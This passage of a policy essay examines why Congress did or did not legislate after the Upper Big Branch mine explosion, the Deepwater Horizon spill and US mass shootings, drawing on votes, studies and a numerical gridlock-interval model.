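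In 2007 Upper Big Branch had 11.6 serious violations per 100 hours of inspection, against 6.19 for underground coal mines as a whole. Under its regulations, MSHA only warned the mine of a potential pattern of violations and told it to cut its rate by 30 per cent within three months. Massey cut the rate by half, and MSHA took no further action. In 2009 the mine should have been on the warning list again, but a programming error left eight citations out of the count, and MSHA discovered the error a week after the explosion. In more than 30 years the agency had not applied the full sanction for a pattern of violations to any mine.

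### The bills named for Robert Byrd

Representative George Miller, a California Democrat who chaired the House labor committee, wrote a bill to strengthen the Mine Act and named it after Robert Byrd, a West Virginia senator and champion of miners who died in June 2010. The first version would also have strengthened the law for other workplaces. The committee approved it 30 to 17, and Republicans objected to the provisions for other workplaces, according to Safety+Health's *House Dems load up, push through, mine legislation*. In December, a month after Democrats lost their House majority, Miller introduced a narrower bill that dealt only with mines.

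This second bill matched the failures at Upper Big Branch quite closely. It would have rewritten the pattern sanction, because companies could delay it by contesting their citations. It would have let MSHA compel testimony in any investigation, a power the agency had only for public hearings, and made tampering with a methane detector a felony. It would also have raised the penalties for warning of inspections, strengthened protection for miners who reported hazards and let the agency ask a court to close a dangerous mine.

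House leaders brought the bill up on 8 December, five days after its introduction, under suspension of the rules. This procedure, meant for bills that hardly anyone opposes, limits debate to 40 minutes, bars amendments from the floor and requires a two-thirds majority. The House voted 214 to 193 in favour, 58 votes short of two-thirds. ProPublica's *House Vote 616* records 213 Democrats in favour and 27 against, and one Republican, Walter Jones of North Carolina, in favour and 166 against.

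Under normal procedure, the bill would have needed only a simple majority in the House, but it probably still wouldn't have become law. Senate Republicans had recently blocked an attempt to pass the Senate version by unanimous consent, according to The Rural Blog's *Mine safety bill defeated* (2010), and they accused Democrats of abandoning talks on a compromise. The bill needed 60 Senate votes and had little chance with only weeks left in the session. A news account carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists called the House defeat "mostly symbolic", but also described the vote as a sign of the coal industry's power to resist regulation after its worst disaster in decades.

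Campaign donations are weak evidence of that power. MapLight's *Democrats Voting Against Mine Safety Bill Took More Money from Mine Owners* reported that opponents of the bill had received an average of $2,587 from mining and manufacturing interests. Donations of that size seldom change a vote, and members from coal districts have other reasons to listen to coal companies. Democrats reintroduced versions of the bill in 2011, 2013 and 2015, but none reached a floor vote in either chamber.

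### Why Congress acted after Sago

Four years earlier, Congress had passed a mine safety law less than six months after a fatal explosion. On 2 January 2006 an explosion at the Sago mine, also in West Virginia, trapped 13 men. One died in the blast, and 11 died of carbon monoxide poisoning while they waited for rescuers. By late May a fire at Massey's Aracoma mine and an explosion at the Darby mine in Kentucky had killed seven more people. The Senate passed the MINER Act without opposition four days after the Darby explosion. The House passed it by 381 votes to 37, and President George W. Bush signed it on 15 June.

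The act required mines to store extra breathable air, install equipment for finding and talking to trapped miners, and have rescue teams close by. Most of the Sago victims had survived the explosion and then run out of air, so legislators could see what was missing without deciding who was at fault. The three disasters also happened at mines with different owners, which made it hard to blame a single firm. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who represented Sago in the House, later recalled West Virginia's whole delegation meeting in Byrd's office to find a common agenda.

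Political conditions were also different in 2006, when Republicans held both chambers of Congress and the presidency, and the two parties had not recently fought a bitter election. One comparison can't separate these influences, but it suggests that a law about equipment is easier to pass than one about punishing employers.

The MINER Act has lasted, but it mainly helps miners survive accidents and did little about the dust and gas that caused the explosion at Upper Big Branch. It also created penalties of up to $220,000 for "flagrant" violations, which are reckless or repeated failures to fix a known danger. Eight violations at Upper Big Branch met the criteria, but MSHA's local office never sent them to headquarters to be considered as flagrant.

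### The case against a new law

The rogue-operator account supports a simple argument against legislation. The argument is that one company caused the disaster through misconduct that was already illegal. Other companies mostly obey the law, so new rules would burden them without stopping the companies that break it. The government should therefore prosecute the offender and use the powers it already has.

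Opponents of the bill relied on most of this argument in the House debate, though nobody laid out all of it (Congressional Record, *Robert C. Byrd Mine Safety Protection Act of 2010*, 2010). Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, agreed that "bad actors" deserved stiff penalties but argued that MSHA was only just beginning to use its existing tools. Capito warned that the bill would hurt mines that operated in good faith. Both also wanted Congress to wait for the investigators. That was a fair request in December 2010, when water still kept investigators out of parts of the mine. But reports from all the main investigations were out by early 2012, and the later bills got no further.

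Supporters of the bill often agreed that the problem lay with a few operators. Nick Rahall, the Democrat whose district included Upper Big Branch, asked colleagues not to blame the whole coal industry and spoke of reining in "very few bad actors". Massey had just announced the retirement of its chief executive, Don Blankenship, whom some people in West Virginia called the Dark Lord, and Rahall warned that "another Voldemort will rise" unless people stayed vigilant. The bill was aimed largely at companies that repeatedly broke the law, and describing the problem that way must have reassured the others. Miller had letters from the heads of two large coal companies, CONSOL Energy and Patriot Coal, thanking him for consulting them, though he didn't claim that they backed every clause. Blaming a rogue operator can therefore lead to a law, but probably a narrow one about penalties.

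The case against Massey was strong. The mine had nearly twice the usual rate of serious violations in 2007, and investigators found deliberate deception as well as neglect. MSHA identified 12 violations by Massey and its subsidiary that contributed to the explosion, all of them violations of existing rules or approved plans. After the disaster, the agency raised the required share of material that can't burn in mine dust to 80 per cent throughout coal mines, up from 65 per cent in some air passages. But Massey hadn't spread enough rock dust to meet even the old standard.

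There is less support for the claim that other mines were different. MSHA had reviewed its own performance after four earlier disasters, at the Jim Walter, Sago, Aracoma and Darby mines, and an outside team had reviewed it after a fifth, at Crandall Canyon. These disasters happened between 2001 and 2007, and only Aracoma belonged to Massey. All five reviews found incomplete inspections, weak supervision and a failure to notice when companies departed from approved plans. The independent panel saw a "remarkable overlap" with Upper Big Branch and feared that the new recommendations would do no more good than the old ones.

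MSHA found many other offenders when it began making surprise "impact inspections." By the end of 2011 it had carried out 387 of them and found almost 7,700 violations, or about 20 per inspection. It chose mines with poor records, so these figures don't describe the average mine. The agency also didn't report that other companies kept two sets of books. Massey may well have been the worst operator in the country, but the inspection system had also failed at other companies' mines.

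Those failures don't by themselves justify the Byrd bill, since Guthrie could reply that MSHA should enforce the law it had. The panel doubted that MSHA could. An inspector might have to check several hundred items on one visit, and the list grew after every disaster. The panel thought that neither more training nor more inspectors would solve this. It suggested making mine companies collect more of the safety data themselves and letting MSHA concentrate on the most dangerous mines. The second idea would need Congress to change the law, because the Mine Act requires four full inspections of every underground mine each year. The Byrd bill kept those inspections and would have extended them to nights and weekends, which would have made surprise visits more effective but added to the inspectors' workload.

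### The prosecution of Don Blankenship

Upper Big Branch is a good test of prosecution as a remedy, because prosecutors pursued the case for more than five years. In October 2011 a jury convicted the mine's head of security of lying to investigators about advance warnings, and the mine's superintendent later pleaded guilty to conspiracy. In December 2011, MSHA (2011) announced a fine of $10.8 million, the largest in its history. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, agreed to a $209 million settlement that ended the corporate criminal case. The agreement left individuals open to prosecution, the US attorney said in a statement quoted by The Pump Handle.

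In November 2014 a grand jury indicted Blankenship. Prosecutors accused him of conspiring to break mine safety standards and of misleading investors and regulators about Massey's safety record, but did not charge him with causing the explosion. In December 2015 a trial jury convicted him of the safety conspiracy, a misdemeanor, and acquitted him of the felonies. The judge gave him the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. His appeals failed, and he continued to blame MSHA for the explosion. In 2018 he ran for the Senate and lost in the Republican primary.

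The heads of large coal companies very rarely go to prison over mine safety, so other executives presumably noticed when Blankenship did. His sentence was short because Congress had made wilful violations of mine safety standards a misdemeanor for first offenders. The Byrd bill could not have applied to what Blankenship had already done, but it would have raised the maximum criminal penalties for any executive who later did the same. Anyone who thinks prosecution is the answer to rogue operators has good reason to support that part of the bill.

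### The same argument after Deepwater Horizon

Fifteen days after the Upper Big Branch explosion, the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, also exploded. The explosion killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history. In June 2010 the leaders of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell's American business appeared before a House subcommittee alongside the head of BP America. BP's rivals testified that they would not have drilled the well as BP had. They had a strong interest in saying so, because the government had just suspended deepwater drilling for all of them.

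They may have been right about the well. But the subcommittee had also compared the five companies' plans for dealing with a large spill in the Gulf and found them almost identical. Several discussed protecting walruses, which do not live there.

President Obama's commission on the spill reported in January 2011, after the bills to tighten drilling rules had expired with the previous Congress. It found many mistakes by BP and two of its contractors, Transocean, which owned the rig, and Halliburton, which supplied the cement to seal the well. The commission called the root causes systemic, partly because the two contractors worked for companies throughout the industry. It also found that the federal regulator had lacked the staff, expertise and independence to oversee deepwater drilling. So there was less reason to blame a single rogue operator for the spill than for the explosion at Upper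 Big Branch, where MSHA had named one company's practices as the root cause.

BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 2012 and agreed to pay $4 billion to settle the criminal case. Prosecutors later dropped the manslaughter charges against its two supervisors on the rig. Blame can also fall on someone much less powerful, as it did when Arizona prosecutors charged the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

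### What MSHA changed by itself

Congress passed no new statute, but MSHA could still write regulations under the 1977 act. It finalized its rock dust rule in June 2011 and split the overstretched district that had inspected Upper Big Branch. In April 2011 it issued pattern notices to two coal mines, the first to face the full sanction under the Mine Act.

The largest change came in January 2013, when MSHA (2013) abolished the warning stage that had let Upper Big Branch avoid the sanction in 2008. It also began to count violations that a company was still contesting. Until then only final orders had counted, so a company could delay the sanction by appealing. These were two of the main loopholes that Miller had wanted Congress to close.

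MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV)* gives two sets of criteria for identifying mines with a pattern of violations. A mine can now qualify under one set with 100 serious violations and 40 of the more severe citations and orders in a year. Upper Big Branch would have been a likely candidate. Miller told the House that in 2009 the mine had 515 violations and 54 orders withdrawing miners from danger. Fewer than one in five of those violations would have had to be serious for the mine to reach 100.

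In October 2013 MSHA issued a pattern notice to Brody No. 1, a West Virginia mine that Patriot Coal had bought some months before. Patriot was one of the two companies whose letters Miller had cited with pride. The following May, despite the much closer scrutiny that the notice brought, coal burst from a wall of the mine and killed two men. Notices have been rare since then, which could mean that the threat works or that MSHA is reluctant to carry it out. MSHA reported that mines it warned in 2010 had greatly reduced their violations, but that doesn't settle the question, because Upper Big Branch had done the same two years before it exploded.

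The rule is more durable than the executive policies on pathogen research because it is a regulation. To replace it, MSHA would have to propose a new rule, take comments and defend the change in court. The rule has survived three changes of president, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of notice* shows it still in force in early 2026. It comes close to lasting reform, though the main doubt is how firmly MSHA enforces it. But the agency couldn't give itself wider subpoena power or turn misdemeanors into felonies. A mine executive convicted today of the offence that sent Blankenship to prison would still face at most a year.

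## When attention fades before the vote: Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and sank two days later. Oil flowed from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. A federal judge later set the amount at 3.19 million barrels, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Five years after BP spill, new rules for offshore drilling aim to boost safety*. That is about 134 million gallons, or 12 times what the Exxon Valdez spilled.

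Congress paid close attention at first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spill Legislation in the 111th Congress* (2010), by early November its committees had held more than 60 hearings on the spill and members had introduced over 150 proposals related to oil spill policy. The House passed a drilling bill that year, though it passed no mine safety bill. The Senate never voted on a drilling bill, and Congress still had passed no new law on offshore drilling safety when the Associated Press (2015) reviewed the changes five years after the accident. One explanation is that attention faded before the Senate could act. Another is that the bill would have lacked the votes even if attention had lasted.

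### The bills of 2010

Under the Oil Pollution Act, a company responsible for an offshore spill owed at most $75 million for economic losses and damage to natural resources, plus the full cost of the cleanup. The first proposal, from Senator Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, would have raised that limit to $10 billion and applied the change to BP. In May he twice asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate move a bill forward if nobody objects. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and then James Inhofe of Oklahoma, both Republicans from oil states, blocked him, as the Los Angeles Times' *Republican senator blocks higher liability cap on oil spills* (2010) reported. In June he introduced a bill with no limit, and it got no further.

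Safety rules met less opposition. On 30 June the Senate energy committee unanimously approved a bill to reform offshore regulation. Legal Planet's *Legislative Response to the Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (2010) calls it the Bingaman-Murkowski bill, after its Democratic sponsor and his Republican partner. In July the House energy committee voted 48 to 0 for new standards on well design, cementing and blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal an out-of-control well.

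The Senate's majority leader, Harry Reid, had promised a broad energy bill, but a proposed cap on carbon emissions split his own party, according to Roll Call's *Reid Punting on Oil Spill Bill* (2010). He gave up on the proposal on 22 July, a week after engineers capped the well. Its lead sponsor, John Kerry, said that day that "we don't have one Republican vote" (Associated Press' *Senate Dems abandon comprehensive energy bill* (2010)).

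Reid introduced a replacement on 28 July. It combined a version of the energy committee's bill with unlimited liability for offshore spills, rebates for energy-saving home improvements, and incentives for electric and natural gas vehicles. Two days later the House passed its own bill, the CLEAR Act, by 209 to 193. That bill included the blowout standards and required drilling companies' chief executives to certify that their wells met them. It also removed the liability limit, added a tax of $2 a barrel and barred companies with bad safety records from new offshore leases. Only two Republicans voted for it, according to the office of Congressman John Garamendi, a California Democrat.

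On 3 August, Reid shelved the Senate bill because he could not find 60 votes. That afternoon, BP began pumping heavy mud into the well to seal it for good. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Democrats shelve oil spill legislation until fall* reported both events. Reid hoped to try again in September, but the Senate did not return to the bill before the November elections, in which Democrats lost the House. In early December, the congressional tracker *Bill Summary & Status* (2010) still listed no action on the energy committee's bill after 28 July. All the unfinished bills expired with that Congress in January 2011.

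### Liability and the drilling moratorium

The liability clause was the main reason the Senate bill failed. Opponents argued that smaller companies could not insure against unlimited losses and would have to leave the Gulf. Inhofe claimed that the largest oil companies would welcome a high limit because it would shut out their smaller rivals. These arguments have some merit, but if a small company causes a large spill, a low limit would leave most of the cost to fishermen, hotel owners and taxpayers. The outcome hardly affected what BP paid. *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Ramseur and Hagerty, 2014) reports that by 2014 the company had paid more than $14 billion in claims and other expenses and had spent as much again on cleanup. The clause mattered for the next spill, which might involve a company that could not or would not pay.

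Both parties had ideas for a compromise. The House voted 399 to 8 to let small producers pool their insurance, though an official of their trade association told Oil & Gas Journal that pooling was not enough while liability stayed unlimited (*House passes bill in response to accident, spill in gulf*, 2010). Murkowski (2010), in *The Demise of the Spill Bill*, described a Republican bill that would have let the president set a liability limit for each project according to its risks, with a shared fund to keep the cost of spills from taxpayers. Nobody reconciled these ideas before the recess, so the dispute over liability held up the drilling rules, much as the quarrel over preemption had held up the oil spill bills of the 1980s.

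Members from oil states also objected to the six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling that the Obama administration had imposed after the explosion. Charlie Melancon, a Louisiana Democrat, repeated the rogue-operator argument, telling the House that the moratorium punished "the innocent along with the guilty" for the poor judgment of "one reckless company". The House voted 216 to 195 to adopt an amendment from Melancon and a Mississippi colleague that would lift the ban for any producer that met new safety requirements and passed an inspection. Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, said people in his state expected the moratorium to do more economic damage than the spill. The Congressional Record's *Measure Read the First Time* (2010) shows that Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, introduced a rival bill that would have ended the ban.

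For a few months, the two sides had something to trade. Murkowski described the Republican bill as setting new safety standards and ending the moratorium once drillers met them. But the administration lifted the moratorium on 12 October, about a month early and without legislation. After that, the industry and its allies had less to gain from a bill.

### How far the spill moved public opinion

Public alarm rose quickly but didn't last. *Focusing Events and Public Opinion* (Bishop, 2014) combined questions from several pollsters into a monthly series on offshore drilling and compared it with polls on how important people considered the environment. After a flat year, opposition to drilling and concern for the environment both rose sharply in April and May 2010. By August both had fallen nearly to their earlier levels, though opposition to drilling stayed somewhat higher than before. Google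 searches for offshore drilling also rose in late April and stayed high until July. Reid introduced his spill bill just as the surge was ending.

In a separate survey, a panel of Americans answered the same question about drilling in September 2008 and again in September and October 2010, when about 1,200 took part. The share who strongly favoured offshore drilling fell from 44 to 20 per cent, and the share who opposed it rose from 24 to 35 per cent. The spill may not explain the whole change, because petrol prices had been unusually high in 2008 and probably made drilling more attractive. Even in 2010, more people supported drilling than opposed it.

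Opinion also moved differently in places that depended on the industry. In 2008, people in counties with offshore drilling and many oil jobs held about the same views as people elsewhere with similar politics. After the spill, they favoured drilling distinctly more than everyone else. Bishop estimated that, for a political moderate in a drilling county who had somewhat favoured drilling in 2008, two more oil jobs per 1,000 in the local economy lowered the chance of opposing drilling in 2010 by about 17 percentage points. Living in a county where oil had washed ashore made no measurable difference once he accounted for the local economy, though the survey reached few people in oiled counties without a drilling industry.

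National polls were a poor guide to how an oil-state senator would vote. The spill made drilling less popular nationally, but Louisiana's senators answered to voters who had been reminded how much their economy depended on it.

### What Congress did pass

President Obama signed three laws in 2010 that dealt partly with oil spills. One made more money available for the Deepwater Horizon response, and another provided $94 million for spill-related programmes. The third was a Coast Guard bill that the House had first passed in October 2009, six months before the explosion. The Congressional Research Service considered it the most substantial of the three, but its oil provisions dealt mainly with ships. One requires two tugs to escort certain double-hulled tankers in Prince William Sound, where the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

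The main law to come out of the spill was the RESTORE Act, which Obama signed on 6 July 2012 as part of a larger bill. It sends 80 per cent of the Clean Water Act fines for the spill to a trust fund for the Gulf coast. The five Gulf states share 35 per cent of the fund equally. A new council spends 30 per cent on restoring ecosystems and divides another 30 per cent among the states, using a formula based on coastal population and how much oil reached their shores. The last 5 per cent supports marine research and related work.

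The Gulf states had good reason to want this money, but the RESTORE Act is not a safety law. A company that spills oil owes the same fine whether the money goes to the Treasury or to Louisiana, so the act gives drillers no new rule to follow or reason to be careful. That also made it easier to support, because members of Congress from the Gulf could secure much of BP's fine for their states without asking anything more of the oil industry. Estimates of the fine ran from $4.5 billion to $17.6 billion.

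Former members of the president's commission on the spill kept grading the response after their work ended. They gave Congress a D in 2012 and a D+ in 2013, when they gave the administration a B and the industry a B- (Efstathiou, 2013). Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator who had co-chaired the commission, said Congress had "yet to enact one piece of legislation to make drilling safer". He wanted it to write the main safety rules into statute, since most existed only as agency rules. The group was also waiting for a fee on drilling companies to pay for inspections and for a review of the $75 million liability limit, which Graham said the BP spill would have reached within days.

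The graders were measuring progress on their own recommendations, so their low marks are not surprising. They also thought drilling had become safer since 2010, even without action by Congress. That makes the need for a statute seem less urgent, though automatic budget cuts were already threatening the inspections that the proposed fee was meant to fund.

### Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon compared

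The Deepwater Horizon disaster killed people and released far more oil than the Exxon Valdez spill, yet only the Exxon Valdez spill led to a major safety law. Several political conditions differed between the two.

| Condition | Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill at hand | A liability bill introduced eight days before the spill | A 2009 bill on federal energy leasing, to which the House added spill provisions |
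| Preparation | 14 years of drafts, hearings and votes | About a month between the main House spill bills and the floor vote |
| Party positions | A Republican president signed a bill that passed both chambers without opposition | Two House Republicans voted yes; no Senate Republican would support Reid's bill |
| Regional interests | The bill regulated tankers, and many coastal states wanted strict rules | The bill regulated drilling, on which many Gulf jobs depended |
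| Time left in that Congress | 21 months | 8 months |
| Later spills | Several tanker spills in June 1989 and another in June 1990 | Pipeline spills in 2010 and 2011 |

The years of preparation before 1989 had not settled the dispute over preemption, but legislators understood it and could decide it with a vote. In 2010, legislators had to design rules for deepwater wells while investigators were still working out why the Deepwater Horizon's well had failed. The Interior Department was better prepared because it had been considering a safety management rule since 2006, and it issued the rule less than six months after the explosion.

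Control of government doesn't fully explain the parties' positions. In 2010 Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, while the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 needed the signature of George H. W. Bush, a Republican with environmental ambitions. The Republicans of 2010 had less reason to help Obama pass an energy bill three months before an election, especially since the House version included a new tax.

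Regional interests differed partly because the accidents were of different kinds. A tanker law raises the cost of shipping oil but lets Alaska keep producing it, whereas a drilling law, with a moratorium already in force, threatened jobs in the places the spill had damaged. Murkowski opposed unlimited liability because it might hurt independent producers in Alaska, even though the Exxon Valdez spill had happened there.

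The timing of the spills within the congressional term also mattered. The Exxon Valdez ran aground less than three months into a new Congress, which left time for the Oil Pollution Act to stall in conference and recover. Eight months after that spill, the House and Senate still had not agreed on a text, so the bill would also have expired if Congress had ended as soon after the spill as it did in 2010.

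### Whether the votes ever existed

Fading attention can't be the whole explanation, because the opposition was there from the start. Murkowski and Inhofe blocked Menendez in May, while oil was pouring into the Gulf and public concern was rising sharply. A single senator can defeat a request for unanimous consent, so the August vote count is better evidence of where the others stood. The Democratic caucus had 59 seats, but EESI (2010), an energy policy group, reported that Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Mark Begich of Alaska opposed removing the liability limit. That left at most 57 votes, and no Republican was willing to add another. Ferrechio (2010) reported in *Senate Dems scrap energy bill for the summer* that some liberals were also unhappy. A few more weeks of oil on the beaches would probably not have produced the three Republican votes needed for unlimited liability.

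A narrower bill might have passed. Two committees had approved safety rules with no votes against, and Murkowski claimed that a bill focused on safety, spill response and protecting taxpayers would have passed "by a wide margin", though the Senate never tested this. She complained that the Senate's leaders had spent the five weeks after her committee's vote counting support for measures unrelated to the spill. But she was defending her party against the charge that it had sided with the oil companies. The bill she wanted would also have ended the moratorium and given coastal states a share of drilling revenue, and Democrats would surely have tried to add their liability clause to it on the floor.

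Divided government didn't prevent the next Congress from agreeing on pipeline safety rules. In January 2012, with Republicans running the House and Democrats the Senate, Obama signed a law that raised penalties for pipeline safety violations and required automatic or remote-controlled shutoff valves on new transmission pipelines. The law followed oil spills from pipelines into the Kalamazoo and Yellowstone rivers, which drew far less attention than the Deepwater Horizon spill.

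The Senate probably had the votes for drilling standards in early July 2010, but it probably never had them for unlimited liability. Reid's delay was understandable, because a popular spill bill could have helped pass an energy bill that had little chance alone. But by the time he gave up on the carbon cap, the well was no longer leaking and the recess was two weeks away. By September the public was no longer alarmed, so neither party lost much by waiting. If the alarm had lasted, Democrats might have felt pressed to drop the liability clause and Republicans to accept the rest.

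Interest kept falling after that. Ramseur (2012), in *Oil Spill Legislation in the 112th Congress*, observed that legislators usually show little interest in spills when petroleum prices are high and the last accident was long ago. Members introduced just over 50 bills with oil spill provisions in 2011 and 2012, and about 15 in the following Congress up to May 2014. The House, now under Republican control, passed several bills to encourage offshore drilling. The liability limit had blocked the Senate bill. In February 2014 the Interior Department proposed raising it to about $134 million, a little over 1 per cent of what Menendez had first asked for.

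## When the parties draw opposite lessons: US mass shootings

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 young children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. President Obama asked Congress to act, but in April 2013 a proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers fell six votes short in the Senate. In June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed its first significant gun safety law in almost 30 years. The law left out most of what Democrats had asked for.

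The worst mass shootings dominate the news, and the parties agree on how the victims died but disagree about what would have saved them. Most Democrats conclude that guns are too easy to get, while most Republicans want better-guarded schools and more law-abiding people able to shoot back. Both parties therefore have proposals ready when a policy window opens, and those proposals often conflict.

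Researchers who analysed the social media posts of 513 members of Congress in 2021 and 2022 found that mass shootings led Democrats to post about guns within about two days, while Republicans showed no such response. Democrats were far more likely to write about legislation and victims, and Republicans about gun rights, police and crime, according to NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school.

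### State laws after a shooting

States regulate guns more than the federal government does, so they offer a better test than Congress. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin 2019; final version in the *Journal of Public Economics*, 2020) covers 20,409 gun bills that state legislators introduced between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It includes shootings that killed at least four people, had no link to gangs, drugs or other crime, and were not mainly attacks on the killer's family or partner.

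The researchers compared gun legislation in states that had had a mass shooting the year before with legislation in other states, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends. This comparison is valid only if where and when shootings happen is unrelated to gun politics. Of the 32 economic, demographic and policy variables they checked, only unemployment predicted where shootings would happen. When they assigned imaginary shootings to states at random, the effects disappeared.

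A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills by about 15 per cent in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death added about 2.3 per cent. Mass shootings caused only 0.13 per cent of gun deaths in the period, but the researchers estimated, very roughly, that one death in a mass shooting prompted as many bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides.

To find out what the enacted laws did, the researchers hired eight people to read short summaries that left out the state and the party in power. Two people classified each law, and they agreed on only 52 per cent of them. The results on whether laws tightened or loosened gun restrictions are based on the 37 per cent that both readers said did one or the other.

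Where Republicans controlled the legislature, a mass shooting roughly doubled the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions. The increase was from a low base, since an average state passed such a law only once every four years. Where Democrats were in control, a mass shooting had no significant effect on laws in either direction. Across the whole period, states passed 872 tightening laws and 312 loosening ones, though some of the tightening laws only raised penalties for gun crimes.

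The result for Democratic states is also weak, because the paper's standard errors are consistent with anything from about a quarter fewer tightening laws to a third more. Shootings that killed ten or more people did lead to more tightening under both parties, but there were only 11 cases in which a state had such a shooting in a given year.

Luca and colleagues suggest that Republicans acted more because their voters cared more. Supporters of gun rights were more likely to write letters and donate money, and gun control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Poliquin later pointed out that Texas stopped requiring a licence to carry a handgun in 2021, two years after a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso. That example is not very convincing, since many Republican states have made the same change without a recent massacre. California's new gun laws after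 the 2015 San Bernardino shooting are a clearer case of a state responding to an attack.

### Why more bills don't mean changed minds

Other evidence suggests that shootings lead to stricter state laws. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *State gun-control laws have surged after high-profile mass shootings* (2022) counted hundreds of measures passed after such shootings. Both findings could be right, because Luca's data stop in 2014, before the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, helped build a stronger gun control movement. His method also misses any reaction that spreads across the country. New York passed a strict gun law a month after Sandy Hook, but the shooting was in Connecticut, so New York serves as a comparison state in his study.

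UCLA Anderson Review cites a count of more than 400 cities and towns, in 20 states, that had passed resolutions against enforcing some of the new gun laws. A state can therefore enact a gun law that has little effect in a county whose sheriff won't enforce it.

In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2025) studied how individual legislators vote on gun bills. Giffords Law Center, a gun control group, had rated more than 15,000 state bills by whether they would strengthen or weaken gun laws. The researchers combined these ratings with voting records to give 14,585 legislators a score for each year from 2011 to 2022. They then compared 90 legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with legislators who never had one.

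After a mass shooting in their district, legislators' average change in voting on gun control was close to zero, and the data rule out a shift of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. School shootings and unusually deadly shootings made no detectable difference either. After Sandy Hook, Newtown's Republican state senator moved sharply towards gun control in his votes, but swings that large were just as common among legislators whose districts had not had a mass shooting.

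Five California legislators told Chen and Kappelman about the pressures they faced. One, a Republican, said party leaders had warned that speaking about gun control would cost "$1,000,000 per Tweet" in spending to defend the seat at the next election. The researchers could not confirm this. By their measure, California is also the most polarised state on guns, so legislators in other states may have more freedom.

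These findings fit with Luca's. A shooting can lead the majority party to introduce more bills of the kind it already favours without changing anyone's mind. However, both studies compare places with shootings to places without them, so neither is well suited to detecting a national shift.

Voters put little pressure on legislators to change. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that a mass shooting reduced the Republican vote by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it occurred, and other researchers have found that school shootings had no effect on elections. A loss that small matters only in close races, where campaign money goes. Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue (2026), in *School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs*, studied political action committees, which distribute much of this money. Gun rights committees gave about 31 per cent more to candidates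 in competitive districts after a fatal school shooting there, according to Stanford Law School's *After Fatal School Shootings, Campaign Cash Surges—and Congress Stays Stuck*. Since Parkland, gun control committees have responded on nearly the same scale.

Several shootings close together seem to have more effect than the same number spread out. *Catalyzing social change* covers 40 years of mass shootings and finds that legislators proposed and passed more gun control bills when shootings were clustered. The Uvalde shooting came ten days after a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Similarly, new tanker spills twice revived interest in the Oil Pollution Act.

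### The gridlock interval

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that a bill's fate usually depends on the "pivot", the legislator whose vote is needed to end a filibuster or override a veto. Gridlock can therefore continue even when one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

In a numerical example, every possible gun policy lies on a line from 0, meaning no restrictions, to 100, meaning a near-total ban. Each politician has a favourite point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Existing law is at 40. The median member of the House, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, favours 50, and the president favours 80. The 60th senator, counting from the strictest to the most permissive, favours 30.

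A bill to tighten the law needs the 60th senator's vote to end debate. This senator already thinks the law is too strict, so they will join the 40 more permissive senators and block the bill. A bill to loosen the law would also fail, because the median House member and the president both want stricter rules. No bill can change a law that lies between 30 and 80, a range called the gridlock interval. Its upper end would be lower if two-thirds of each chamber were ready to override the president's veto.

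Now suppose that a mass shooting makes all three want stricter laws.

| | Before | After a shift of 8 points | After a shift of 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60th senator | 30 | 38 | 46 |
| House median | 50 | 58 | 66 |
| President | 80 | 88 | 96 |
| Existing law | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Limit on a new law | No bill can pass | No bill can pass | 52 |

After a shift of 8 points, everyone wants stricter laws than before, but the 60th senator still favours a law weaker than the existing one, at 40, so nothing passes. After a shift of 16 points, this senator favours 46 and will accept any bill between 40 and 52, because all of these are closer to 46 than the existing law is. The House median would like 66 and the president 96, but both prefer a bill just short of 52 to the existing law. *Revolving Gridlock*, by David Brady and Craig Volden, adds that bargaining will probably produce something between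 46 and 52, since the 60th senator can hold out for a bill closer to 46.

If the alarm fades and all three return to their original positions, the new law stays in place. A law near 52 is still inside the original interval of 30 to 80, so nobody can repeal it. This helps explain Birkland's point that a law passed during a public alarm can outlast it.

A shooting can also push politicians apart. If the House median and the president each move up by 10 points while the 60th senator moves down by 10, the three on average want a stricter law than before, but the interval widens from 50 points to 70. A shock may be less likely to divide politicians where party positions are less settled, as they still were on AI in 2026.

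Sometimes the existing law moves out of the interval without anyone changing their views. Brady and Volden give the example of the federal minimum wage, which stayed at $3.35 an hour through most of the 1980s because liberals could block a cut and conservatives could block a rise. Inflation eroded its value until many in the middle wanted a higher wage, and Congress raised it under a Republican president.

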